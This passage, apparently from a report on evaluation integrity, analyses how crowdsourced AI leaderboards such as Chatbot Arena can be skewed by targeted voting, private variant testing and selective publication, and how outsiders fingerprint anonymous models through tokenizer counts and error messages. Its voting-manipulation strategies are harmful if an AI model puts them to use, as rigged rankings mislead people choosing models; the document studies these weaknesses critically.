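A developer may also gain by submitting copies of its own model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves that Bradley-Terry rankings are vulnerable to this even if all voters have the same preferences and the statistical model describes them correctly. In the Borda example above, by contrast, the extra candidate changed the result because the voters disagreed.

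### Choosing prompts that suit the target

A manipulator can also help a model by asking for things it does well. Someone promoting a model that is unusually good at Hungarian can write every prompt in Hungarian and vote honestly. This adds more Hungarian battles to the data, and the model does better in those than in others.

Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each target model ranked highest, then simulated adding up to 10,000 copies of recorded battles in that language. Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. Ranks began to move with as few as 500 added battles.

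The size of these gains is doubtful, because a language needed only 20 recorded battles to qualify. If a model happened to do well in 20 Croatian battles, copying them hundreds of times would make luck look like solid evidence. New Croatian prompts might produce quite different results. The researchers also found that models gained more when their best language had fewer battles, which supports this doubt.

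A second test is more convincing because it used broader categories, sorting prompts by whether they called for creativity, mathematics, specialist knowledge or complex reasoning. These categories probably contain many more battles than Croatian or Scots do, but the largest gain was still 14 places. A site would also find such prompts much harder to spot than a sudden increase in Croatian ones.

Adding copies and choosing prompts at the same time raised one model by 45 places out of a possible 54. A typical manipulator could expect a much smaller gain, because only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places.

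### Larger leaderboards and new models

Fleisig and colleagues repeated the attacks on datasets from a quarter to twice the original size. Manipulating the same percentage of votes produced about the same gain at every size, so the number of votes needed grows in proportion to the dataset. In the original data, gaining two or three places took up to 2,000 votes, or 2% of the total. On Arena's main text leaderboard, which had 9.2 million votes in November 2026, 2% would be about 185,000 votes. The simulated numbers apply more directly to Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, which Fleisig and colleagues say have about as many votes as their dataset.

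The total can be misleading for a new model, however, because the model has had few battles so far. Suppose a model is in 15th place, 34 points behind the leader, which was the actual gap in November 2026. It has had 3,000 battles against opponents of equal strength and won half of them. To gain 34 points, it has to raise its win rate to 54.9%. About 325 extra wins would be enough, giving it 1,825 wins in 3,325 battles. If it had started with 30,000 battles, it would need about 3,250 extra wins.

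New models also appear in battles more often. The two Yi-Lightning models that Zhao and colleagues found on Arena in 2024 were each in about a fifth of battles. At that rate, a manipulator who always recognised the model could cast 325 votes in about 1,600 interactions. This is a rough calculation, and honest votes would gradually pull the score back. Still, on a large leaderboard, the newest models' scores are much easier to manipulate than those of established models.

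Crowding also makes large jumps easier. In tests by Fleisig and colleagues, the best predictor of how far voting could lift a model was the number of rivals rated up to 50 points above it. The top of Arena's table was even more crowded in November 2026.

### How few votes separate the leaders

A ranking can be fragile even if nobody is manipulating it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) had to remove only two votes from a dataset of 57,477 Arena votes to change the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 Turbo to another. (This is a different Huang from the lead author of the voting simulation.) Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

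Trying every possible set of votes to remove would take far too long, so the researchers use an approximation. They estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two closely ranked models, remove the votes that contribute most, and recalculate the scores exactly. If the order changes, the ranking depended on those votes. The method can miss fragile rankings, but the exact recalculation confirms every change it finds.

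Both of the decisive votes were upsets, in which the second-placed model lost to Vicuna 13B, ranked 43rd, and to StripedHyena Nous 7B, ranked 45th. In the Bradley-Terry calculation, a vote's pull on a model's score is proportional to the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the expected one. A model that leads its opponent by 400 points should win 91% of the time, so a win exerts an upward pull of 0.09 and a loss a downward pull of 0.91, about ten times as strong. A manipulator's votes therefore have the most effect when they make a rival lose to a model it should easily beat.

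Other leaderboards varied widely in how many votes it took to change the top model:

| Leaderboard | Votes removed | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

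MT-bench, the most robust, compares only six models, using 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. Huang, Shen and colleagues think the questions and judges probably explain its robustness. The small number of models may also help, because it leaves fewer models with close scores.

The Chatbot Arena result is less alarming than it sounds, because two models with almost equal scores will change places easily under any scoring method. In the same test on nearly 110,000 NBA games, removing only 17 changed the top team. The researchers also had to search the whole dataset for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking. When they removed 1% of the votes at random (about 575), the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials.

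Arena also publishes ranks that treat models as tied if their margins of error overlap. Changing the top group under that system took 29 votes instead of two, still only 0.05% of the data. When two models are a few points apart, which one is first doesn't mean much.

Outsiders can't rig a leaderboard by deleting other people's votes, but adding a vote has roughly the opposite effect of removing one, so a few well-chosen upsets could probably reverse a near-tie. Enough careless voting can also change the rankings. According to Huang, Shen and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of votes with random ones, and two models moved by up to five places.

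### What recorded votes can't show

The main voting simulations assume that the site accepts every vote the manipulator casts. A real site can make manipulation harder by requiring a login, blocking bots and limiting how many votes one person casts. The simulations also give every model an equal chance of appearing, while Arena adjusts those chances. With 427 models equally likely to appear, the 3,127 votes for Claude's climb would take about 700,000 interactions instead of 206,000. The real number could be lower if Arena no longer uses its older models in battles.

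A manipulator who works slowly to avoid attention might also need months. New models would join the leaderboard in that time, and the detector would have to be trained to tell them from the target. Most of the simulations hold the list of models fixed. They also treat the recorded votes as honest, which nobody can check from the data alone. If some of those votes came from earlier manipulation, the starting ranking was already wrong.

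In other respects, the simulations may underestimate how much a well-placed manipulator could move a ranking. A company could use its server logs to identify its own model's answers with almost no errors, so it would waste few votes on misidentified answers. It could also vote while its model was new, when the model appears often and has few votes.

For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not try their attacks on a live leaderboard. Cho and Kim say their interaction counts are useful for comparing strategies but not as estimates of what an attack on a real site would require. The finding that voting against the leaders halves the number of interactions needed for o3 is therefore more reliable than the figure of 22,200 interactions.

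## Audits of a live leaderboard: private variants and selective publication

A developer can raise its place on an arena without recognising any answers or casting any votes. It submits several private variants, which are unreleased versions of a model under code names, gets each one's score from the site, and releases the best. This works even if every voter is honest, and blinding doesn't prevent it because the developer knows its own code names and chooses which variant to release.

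Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated the extent of private variant testing and selective publication at Arena. Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere's Command and Aya models compete on the site. They disclose this in the paper and say they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in fewer battles than commercial rivals.

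### Finding the private variants

Arena leaves private tests out of the data it publishes, so the researchers collected their own. Between January and March 2025, they used a script to start 5,864 battles on the site, about 150 a day. The script asked the models "Who are you?", sometimes also asking them to name only themselves and whoever trained them. Arena discards the votes from such battles, which kept the study from affecting the ranking. As a further precaution, the script then asked a question with one obvious answer, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. After the vote, the site displayed the models' code names, and the researchers matched each one to the company the model had named.

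"The Leaderboard Illusion" linked 64 private variants to ten providers but could not identify another 14, including "kiwi" and "pegasus". On the main leaderboard, Meta had 27 variants, Google ten and Amazon seven. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that can read images. Meta released its Llama 4 models shortly afterwards, so its count may be unusually high compared with those of companies that had no launch coming up. The paper says that Meta tested all 27 in March, but the paper's own records show one of them, "frost", in battles on February 17.

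Models sometimes name the wrong developer, so these attributions are estimates. The evidence is strong for most of Meta's variants. "Kronus" identified itself as Meta's 73 times and "polus" 57 times. The evidence is weaker for seven variants called "unicorn-engine", which gave only 18 such answers between them. The method also clearly misidentified several of Arena's own experimental systems, which said they were ChatGPT. Singh and colleagues reassigned them only because the code names matched a known Arena project. Still, when Arena replied to the paper, it disputed several other numbers but not the 27 variants attributed to Meta.

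Private testing also seems to have happened before 2025. Google took first place on November 14, 2024, OpenAI took it on November 20, and Google regained it the next day with another version of Gemini. A week is too short to build a new model, so Google probably had several versions in testing at once.

Knowing the code names would also help a company vote for its own variants. Singh and colleagues mention this risk but did not look for such votes, which would have been hard to detect with the data they had.

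### Why the best of several scores is too high

Every score contains some luck, because it comes from a limited number of votes. A developer that tests several variants and keeps the highest score tends to keep a lucky one.

Suppose two identical variants each have a true score of 1200, and chance makes each measured score six points too high or too low, with equal probability. In three of the four equally likely combinations, at least one variant scores 1206, and in the fourth both score 1194. The better score therefore averages 1203, three points above the true score.

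The general proof works the same way. Let F(x) be the chance that one variant scores x or less. If the errors are independent, the chance that all N variants score x or less is F(x) multiplied by itself N times, or F(x)^N. For example, one variant has a 50% chance of scoring below the midpoint, but ten variants have only about a 0.1% chance of all doing so. The average gain from picking the best is the area between the two curves:

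average gain = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

F(x) is never smaller than F(x)^N, so the gain is positive whenever there are at least two variants and their scores vary at all.

Its size depends on how much the scores vary. Singh and colleagues calculate that a score based on n votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

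### How large the gain could be

The paper's best-known estimate is also its least reliable. The main text reports that testing ten variants raised the best score in a simulation by about 100 points, but an appendix reports a gain of 50 points from 20 variants in the same simulation. They can't both be right, because testing 20 variants must raise the best score at least as much as testing ten. The revised paper still contains both figures, and Singh and colleagues' slides for the NeurIPS conference include neither.

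The simulation draws each variant's score from a bell curve centred on 1200 and keeps the highest. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on this simulation, Arena correctly objects that the researchers chose the curve's width themselves and that the width alone determines the result. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a width, measured as the standard deviation, of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires only about 27. Neither value comes from measurements of real private variants, whose scores only Arena and the developers have.

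If all the variants are identical, the two estimates of the gain are close. Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, while Arena's simulation with real Arena data gave about 11. The paper's formula is an approximation that somewhat overestimates the gain, and the exact average for a normal distribution is 14 points.

Real variants differ, though, because developers change the training data or settings between them. The table shows the average gain after 3,000 votes per variant, first for identical variants and then for variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an example value from the paper. The last column shows how much of the second gain is luck.

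| Variants tested | Gain, identical variants | Gain, differing variants | Part of that due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 12 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 10 points | 32 points | 3 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 42 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 47 points | 4 points |

If the variants really differ, most of the gain reflects voters' actual preference for the chosen variant. Luck contributes little because 3,000 votes are enough to tell most of the variants apart. The lucky part of a model's score also falls by about half if the model keeps its 3,000 test votes and then collects 3,000 new ones.

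Arena therefore argues that private testing mostly helps developers find their best model, which is what a good benchmark should do. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that a company that tests 27 variants can outrank a company with better models that tests only one. In another of their simulations, a model family with a lower average score came out ahead this way. The released model would deserve its score, but the ranking would partly measure how many variants each company had tested. The variant that voters like best may also not be the best one for other purposes, and more votes on the same site cannot settle whether it is.

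### The live test

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues tested whether the effect occurs on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model that processes images. They did not tell Arena that the copies were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them.

The paper gives these scores without error margins, although Arena says it had supplied them. Arena's reply gives the margins as ±27 points for the higher score and about ±20 for the lower one, which it lists as 1054. The margin for the difference between the two scores is therefore √(27² + 20²), or about 34 points. The measured difference was only 17 points, so chance could easily have produced it.

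Arena presents this as a rebuttal, but picking the best score helps a developer even when the scores differ only by chance. Two identical models ended up four places apart, and a developer free to choose could have published the higher score. The better objection is that the test exaggerates the usual size of the effect. If the margins are 95% confidence intervals, as is customary, ±27 points corresponds to only about 600 votes. After 3,000 votes each, two identical models would typically be about seven points apart.

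The researchers also submitted two different variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. Neither the paper nor Arena's reply gives the margins of error for this pair. If they were similar to those of the smaller model, the 38-point gap would be slightly larger than chance would normally explain. However, the paper describes the two scores as the "extreme ends", which may mean the researchers picked the widest gap they saw. One pair is also too little to show how much private variants usually differ.

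### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-documented case of a developer tailoring a model to Arena's voters is Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a provider (Meta) that tested 27 private variants before one model (a version of Llama 4 Maverick) appeared publicly in second place.

The version on the leaderboard differed from the one Meta had released for download. In an April 8 statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena identified the ranked model as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" and called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". It published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so people could read the answers, and added the downloadable version to the site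 to be ranked separately.

The votes behind that second place could all have been honest, since people apparently did like the experimental version's answers. But anyone who chose Llama 4 Maverick because of its rank would have got a different model, and more votes would not have corrected that. The statement doesn't specify how Meta customised the model or whether it was one of the 27 variants that Singh and colleagues found.

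### Who gets the battles and the prompts

Battles also give developers real prompts from the public. A company that serves its model from its own computers receives every prompt sent to the model. A developer whose model runs on someone else's computers had to ask Arena for data and could get at most 20% of the battles involving its model.

Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from the battle counts on the public leaderboard. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%. Private variants increase a company's share further. Cohere collected 5.9% of the prompts when it had one variant on the site and 19.4% when it had three.

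Arena objected that the paper undercounted open models, saying that they took part in 40.9% of battles by Arena's own statistics, not the 8.8% it attributes to the paper. Most of the disagreement is about definitions. The paper separates fully open-source models, which had 8.9% of the data, from "open-weight" models such as Llama, which had 29.7%. Anyone can download open-weight models, but their licences are more restrictive. Together the two groups had 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

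Some models also appeared far more often than others. On January 31, 2025, Google's private variant "enigma" was in 52 of the 152 battles the script started, or 34%. The highest daily share for any model from Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. Each figure is the company's highest over many models and days, so both have the same upward bias as the best of several scores. Companies with more models on the site also had more chances of an extreme day. But chance can't explain a tenfold difference in samples of this size. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. It also gave new models extra battles, and every private variant is new.

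The prompts are useful to developers partly because users repeat them. Cohere's records contained 197,217 single-question conversations from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, removing duplicates and near-duplicates eliminated 20% of a month's prompts. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A developer with one month's prompts therefore has a small part of the next month's test and a good idea of what the other prompts will be like.

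Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing, averaging ten or fewer battles in a period of about seven weeks in spring 2025, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. The share was modestly lower for proprietary models, at 80%, than for the two kinds of open models, at 88% to 89%.

Retiring models can distort the ranking if the questions change afterwards. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model D usually lost to model B on the first kind and usually won on the second. When D stayed in the battles while the second kind became more common, its score reflected both. When they removed D halfway through, its score stayed too low, and the order of the other models changed as well. The mix of real prompts also changes, with Russian prompts, for example, rising from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Arena reweights votes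 and, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, improved its method in July 2025, but reweighting can't show how a retired model would have handled newer questions.

### What training on Arena data does

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena data helps a model do better on Arena-style questions. They trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. The copies differed only in whether 0%, 30% or 70% of their training examples came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of general instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

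They then gave each copy and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B 500 English questions from ArenaHard, a fixed test of difficult prompts written by Arena's visitors. GPT-4o judged which answer was better. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, served as a comparison.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
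| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%, which is the paper's "112%" gain. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that increase against the same opponent corresponds to about 200 points. A company would not necessarily gain 200 points on Arena with such data, because, as Arena points out, ArenaHard is a static test with an AI judge and no human votes. The researchers defend using ArenaHard by citing a 98.6% correlation between its rankings and Arena's. That correlation comes from comparing many different models, and it may not hold for a model trained on data that closely resembles the test. Training could have given the model a style that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do.

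The experiment shows that training on Arena prompts improves performance on other Arena prompts. It is weaker evidence of overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of a test without improving in general. MMLU scores barely changed, but MMLU measures knowledge, and training on conversations is unlikely to add much. A test on ordinary conversations collected outside Arena would have been more informative. If the Arena-trained copies had improved there too, the data would have made them better assistants in general. The copies also started from a low baseline. A large company's model has already had extensive training on conversations, so it would probably gain less from the same data, though the company may have far more of it.

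### Was private testing secret and selective?

"The Leaderboard Illusion" calls private testing an unstated policy for a few preferred companies. Arena answers that the policy had been public since March 1, 2024. Independent evidence supports this, since Willison (2024) quoted the policy on April 30 of that year, including the rule that developers could test unreleased models anonymously.

The quoted passage doesn't mention testing several variants of one model at once, which lets a provider pick the best score. In its reply, Arena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that all providers could do this, and a mid-2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* includes the rule. Anonymous testing was therefore public knowledge before the paper came out, but Arena apparently had not written down that providers could test many variants in parallel.

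The evidence on favouritism is less clear. Arena says any developer may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that large companies submit more because they build more models. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But Cohere had submitted at least some of those for the study, and had never run private tests before. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs, which may not have known they could ask or may have had nothing to test.

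Arena first responded that it publishes a score only for the model a company actually releases. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that this avoids the main question, because it does not stop a company from testing dozens of models and releasing the one with the highest score. The Decoder reported that Arena also disputed that submitting several variants automatically brings an advantage. Arena's own simulation, with a gain of 11 points from 50 identical models, shows that on average it does, although the advantage is small and temporary.

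### The rules in 2026

Arena changed its rules after the dispute, but developers can still choose among private scores. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows several variants and sets no fixed limit beyond the site's capacity, both in the version dated April 30, 2026, and in a copy from October. A developer can withdraw a private variant at any time but can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

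The main new safeguard is the "preliminary" tag, which Arena introduced on September 18, 2025 for any model that it tested anonymously before release. In its reply to the paper, Arena had promised something narrower. It would mark a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and would do so until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. The new policy is vaguer about when to remove the tag. It requires only "enough fresh votes" and doesn't specify whether the older votes still count afterwards.

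Other rules address what happened with Llama 4 Maverick. A company can have a model's score published before general release if it publicly commits to releasing the model within two weeks and confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, one of the changes Singh and colleagues had asked for.

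It has not adopted their two most important recommendations, to publish the scores of all private variants permanently and to set a public limit on their number, for example three at a time. The policy also doesn't require the milder measure Willison had asked for, a note beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and their scores. Under the policy's minimum of 1,000 votes, a developer that tested 27 identical variants could expect the best one to score about 22 points too high, nearly two-thirds of the gap between first and fifteenth place on the main text leaderboard in November 2026. Readers would see from the tag that such a score might change, but they couldn't know that it was the best of 27.

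## Case reports: unnamed models, guessed identities and suspected rigging

In the attribution experiments, the researchers already knew which models they were testing. Outsiders faced a harder problem in 2026, when several companies released new models under code names and identified themselves only days later.

Four of these models appeared on OpenRouter, which calls them "stealth" models. Users there choose a model by its code name, so there are no battles or votes. The fifth, the video model HappyHorse, competed in blind battles on Artificial Analysis' video leaderboard.

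| Code name | Appeared in 2026 | Main guesses | Actual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | February 6 | Zhipu's GLM-5 | GLM-5 |
| Hunter Alpha | March 11 | DeepSeek V4 | Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro |
| HappyHorse | By April 8 | Alibaba's WAN 2.7 | A separate Alibaba model |
| Elephant Alpha | April 13 | Qwen, GLM, Mistral or DeepSeek | Ant Group's Ling-2.6-flash |
| Ox Alpha | August 20 | A new GLM-5 model, or one from Xiaomi, DeepSeek or Microsoft | Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash |

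In each case, the developer revealed that the model was its own. Outsiders had already named the right company for Pony Alpha and HappyHorse, and most had for Ox Alpha. They were wrong about the other two. Five cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but some kinds of clue clearly worked better than others.

### How a tokenizer gives a model away

Before a language model reads text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which differs between developers. One vocabulary may have a single token for "elephant", while another builds the word from "ele", "p", "h" and "ant".

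OpenRouter reports how many tokens each request used, and this is enough to test for a particular tokenizer. The blogger davedean (2026), in *Identifying Pony Alpha*, did so two days after the model appeared. The method works as follows:

1. Send a short prompt such as "Hello" and note the token count. It might be 2,014, because it includes any hidden instructions.
2. Send "Hello elephant". If the count is now 2,018, the added word took four tokens. The hidden instructions are the same both times, so they cancel out.
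3. Repeat this with text that tokenizers tend to split differently, such as long numbers, emoji, Russian or Chinese.
4. Run the same text through the published tokenizers of likely developers and compare the counts.

The table shows six of the 17 strings that davedean tried:

| Text | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello, world!" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
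| 123456789012345 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Two Russian words | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Eight Chinese characters | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Two GLM control markers | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Three emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

Control markers are reserved strings that tell a model, for example, where a text begins. A tokenizer counts a marker as one token if the marker is in its vocabulary, and otherwise splits it into several. Pony Alpha counted GLM's two markers as two tokens and none of the other three tokenizers did, which is strong evidence that Pony Alpha uses GLM's tokenizer.

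GLM-4 matched Pony Alpha on 16 of the 17 strings, Qwen2.5 on 11, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 on ten each. These totals understate the gap, because six of the strings, including "Hello, world!", gave the same count with every tokenizer. On the other 11, GLM-4 matched ten times, Qwen2.5 five times and the other two four times each. GLM-4 differed only on the emoji string, and davedean took this as a sign that the developer had slightly updated the tokenizer.

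Developers tend to keep a tokenizer for a long time, so this method can identify the family of an unreleased model but not its version. The blogger guessed GLM-5 partly because of reports that Zhipu would release it in February. Zhipu confirmed the guess five days after Pony Alpha appeared, according to a Reuters report that TechCentral carried in March.

This method wouldn't work in an Arena battle, because voters see only the answers, not the token counts. It is useful mainly to someone who can access the unnamed model through a developer interface.

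### Hunter Alpha and Elephant Alpha: two wrong guesses

Many developers thought Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's long-awaited V4 model. Its profile page listed about a trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens, which matched rumours about V4. When Reuters tested it, its answers gave a training cutoff of May 2025, the same as DeepSeek's chatbot. They also described it as a Chinese model but did not name its developer when asked.

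Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer quoted by TechCentral, considered Hunter Alpha's way of reasoning "probably the strongest signal" that it came from DeepSeek, because reasoning style is hard to disguise. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent AI tests, disagreed and concluded that the model was probably not DeepSeek V4, because it handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's existing models and showed signs of a different internal design.

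Ozkul was right. On March 18, a week after the model appeared, Xiaomi said the model was an early test version of MiMo-V2-Pro, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. The head of Xiaomi's model team, Luo Fuli, had worked at DeepSeek, which might explain some resemblance in reasoning style, although the reports contain no direct evidence for this.

Models from several companies can share the traits that misled people. Knowledge cutoffs often coincide, and a million-token limit is weak evidence of who built a model. Reasoning style may be more distinctive, but nobody outside DeepSeek had confirmed examples from V4 for comparison.

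People guessing the identity of Elephant Alpha had even less evidence. OpenRouter said only that it came from a well-known lab that releases open models. Some people suggested Alibaba's Qwen because the model could handle long texts and used few tokens. Others suggested Zhipu because it had been behind Pony Alpha. *Elephant Alpha* (AI Engineer Programming, 2026) also listed Mistral and DeepSeek, but noted that the technical evidence was lacking. All four guesses were wrong. Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay, revealed in its launch announcement that the model was Ling-2.6-flash.

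### Ox Alpha: the same clue pointed to two companies

Ox Alpha received the most detailed investigation. A developer known as unclecode built modelprint, a tool that runs nine technical tests on an unnamed model and compares the results with those of known models. SiliconANGLE reported in *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) that Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six of the nine tests, including all four token counts. No other lab's best candidate matched more than two of the four counts.

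According to the tool's documentation, such matches "prove shared infrastructure, not identity". Two different models can run on the same systems, and one company can use another's tokenizer.

Other people examined the errors a service returns when a user requests a setting that doesn't exist, since the wording may reveal whose software produced them. Ox Alpha's errors about reasoning settings resembled GLM-5.3's, according to the Chinese technology site 极客公园's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026). So did some of its answers at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. But Ox Alpha could process images and video, while the public GLM-5.3 worked mainly with text, so many people guessed that Ox Alpha was an unreleased version of GLM-5.3 with those abilities added.

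That was very close to the truth, but some testers suspected Xiaomi, which had already released one model anonymously. Another analysis concluded that Ox Alpha used cl100k_base, a tokenizer from OpenAI. According to the newsletter *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, this weakened the case for a Chinese developer and shifted speculation to MAI 2, an upcoming Microsoft model.

Both sides relied on tokenizer evidence, and its reliability depends on which strings are tested. In davedean's test, more than a third of the strings gave the same token count for all four candidates. Someone who used mostly such strings could find many matches with the wrong tokenizer.

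Zhipu, now called Z.ai, said on August 26 that the model was its own, six days after the model's debut. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) reported the announcement that day, and OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) now also identifies the model as GLM-5.3-Flash.

### HappyHorse: an unknown model in first place

Of the five cases, HappyHorse most resembles an Arena battle, because people judged its videos without knowing which model had made them. According to *Happy Horse 1.0* (2026), it led Artificial Analysis' ranking for video without sound on April 8 with 1,355 points, ahead of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 with 1,273. The margins of error were 11 and 8 points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. By the usual formula, an 82-point lead means winning about 62% of battles.

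Some people guessed that HappyHorse was WAN 2.7, the next model in Alibaba's WAN series. WaveSpeedAI's *What Is HappyHorse-1.0?* describes mostly circumstantial reasons for this guess. Chinese companies had often tested models anonymously before a launch, and WAN was due for a new version. WAN 2.6 had only 1,189 points, so the guess could be right only if WAN 2.7 was a very large improvement.

Alibaba then confirmed that it had made HappyHorse, Dao Insights reported in *HappyHorse 1.0*. According to 极客公园, the model came from the company's ATH innovation team, so the guess was right about the company but apparently wrong about the model. The guess is weak evidence that people can recognise a video model by sight, because the published reasoning didn't depend on how the videos looked.

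### Blind test or publicity?

Companies have a good reason to test models anonymously. OpenRouter's co-founder Alex Atallah said the aim with an earlier stealth model, Quasar Alpha, was to see how people used and rated it when they didn't know the developer. Anonymity can especially help a little-known company. 极客公园 argues that developers abroad have heard of many Chinese AI companies but never tried their models, and may be more willing to try a free anonymous model than one with an unfamiliar brand.

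The same article says that anonymity becomes a form of marketing when the company picks the right site, and the usage figures fit that view. Elephant Alpha reached about 100 billion tokens a day, according to Ant Group. Hunter Alpha processed more than a trillion tokens in total, according to Xiaomi's model team. Netcraft's *Nobody Claimed Ox Alpha, So Its Impersonators Went Unchallenged* (2026) reported that Ox Alpha peaked at more than five trillion in one day. But the models were also free, so the figures don't show how much of the interest came from their anonymity.

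Patrick Collison, who had a stake in the outcome because his company Stripe was acquiring OpenRouter, publicly called Ox Alpha "very impressive", according to tbreak. *Mystery AI Model Was Xiaomi's, Not DeepSeek's* reported that Xiaomi's shares rose by as much as 5.8% on the day after the company said Hunter Alpha was its model. Xiaomi had announced a new model at the same time, which may have mattered more to investors than the earlier secrecy.

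OpenRouter's stealth releases are poor blind tests because users know they are trying a much-discussed new model, and many have already read guesses about who made it. Someone who believed that Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek V4, for example, was judging it with the wrong brand in mind.

Early excitement can also rest on very little testing. Developer Ben Davis ran Ox Alpha on ten programming tasks and scored it above 80%, well ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Davis warned that ten tasks were too few because each was worth ten percentage points. On the full set, Ox Alpha was roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium setting.

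HappyHorse was different because its rank came from blind comparisons. Provided that voters didn't recognise the model, its anonymity could both reduce bias during voting and generate publicity once it reached first place.

### Recognising models without software

In *Are LMARENA.ai Scores Skewed by Industry Insiders?* (2025), AI researcher Samuel Müller tested whether a person can recognise models from their answers alone. He made a game with answers from Grok-2, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash and played it himself.

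In the easy version, each round showed two answers from each model, and the player had to match them up. Müller got 17 of 20 rounds right, with no practice. In the hard version, which had no second answer, he got 13 of 20. Guessing would get about 3.3 rounds right in either version, or one in six. That is the chance of putting three names in the right order, so a round apparently counted only if all three were correct. The chance of getting 13 or more rounds right by guessing is about one in 500,000.

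The clues were much like those classifiers use. GPT-4o and Grok often used headers and numbered lists. Gemini tended to use proper multiplication and division signs, and Grok tended to include encouraging phrases such as "I'm here to help". Most of the questions were ordinary, such as how fast Usain Bolt runs or whether to drink coffee after 1pm, so a voter wouldn't need to ask anything suspicious to get useful clues.

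This test had only one participant, who designed the game and had played 20 easy rounds just before the hard ones. It used only three models, all from different companies, so the task was much easier than it would be on Arena. The result shows that a careful reader can learn to tell a few models apart, but it is little evidence of how many ordinary voters do so.

Müller's main concern was company employees, who see their own model's answers every day. If half of OpenAI's roughly 2,000 employees had voted once a day for a year, they would have cast about 365,000 votes, more than 10% of the 2.7 million on Arena at the time. Employees might favour their own model without meaning to cheat, because they had built it to suit their taste. The calculation is hypothetical, and Müller had no data on how often employees voted.

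### A contest with numbered entries

People can also guess the identities of anonymous entrants in scientific contests. In CASP, a long-running contest, teams predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, and assessors see a number for each team instead of its name. In the 2020 contest, group 427's predictions were so much more accurate than the rest that the assessor Andrei Lupas guessed they came from DeepMind's AlphaFold. He later said that most people had guessed the same.

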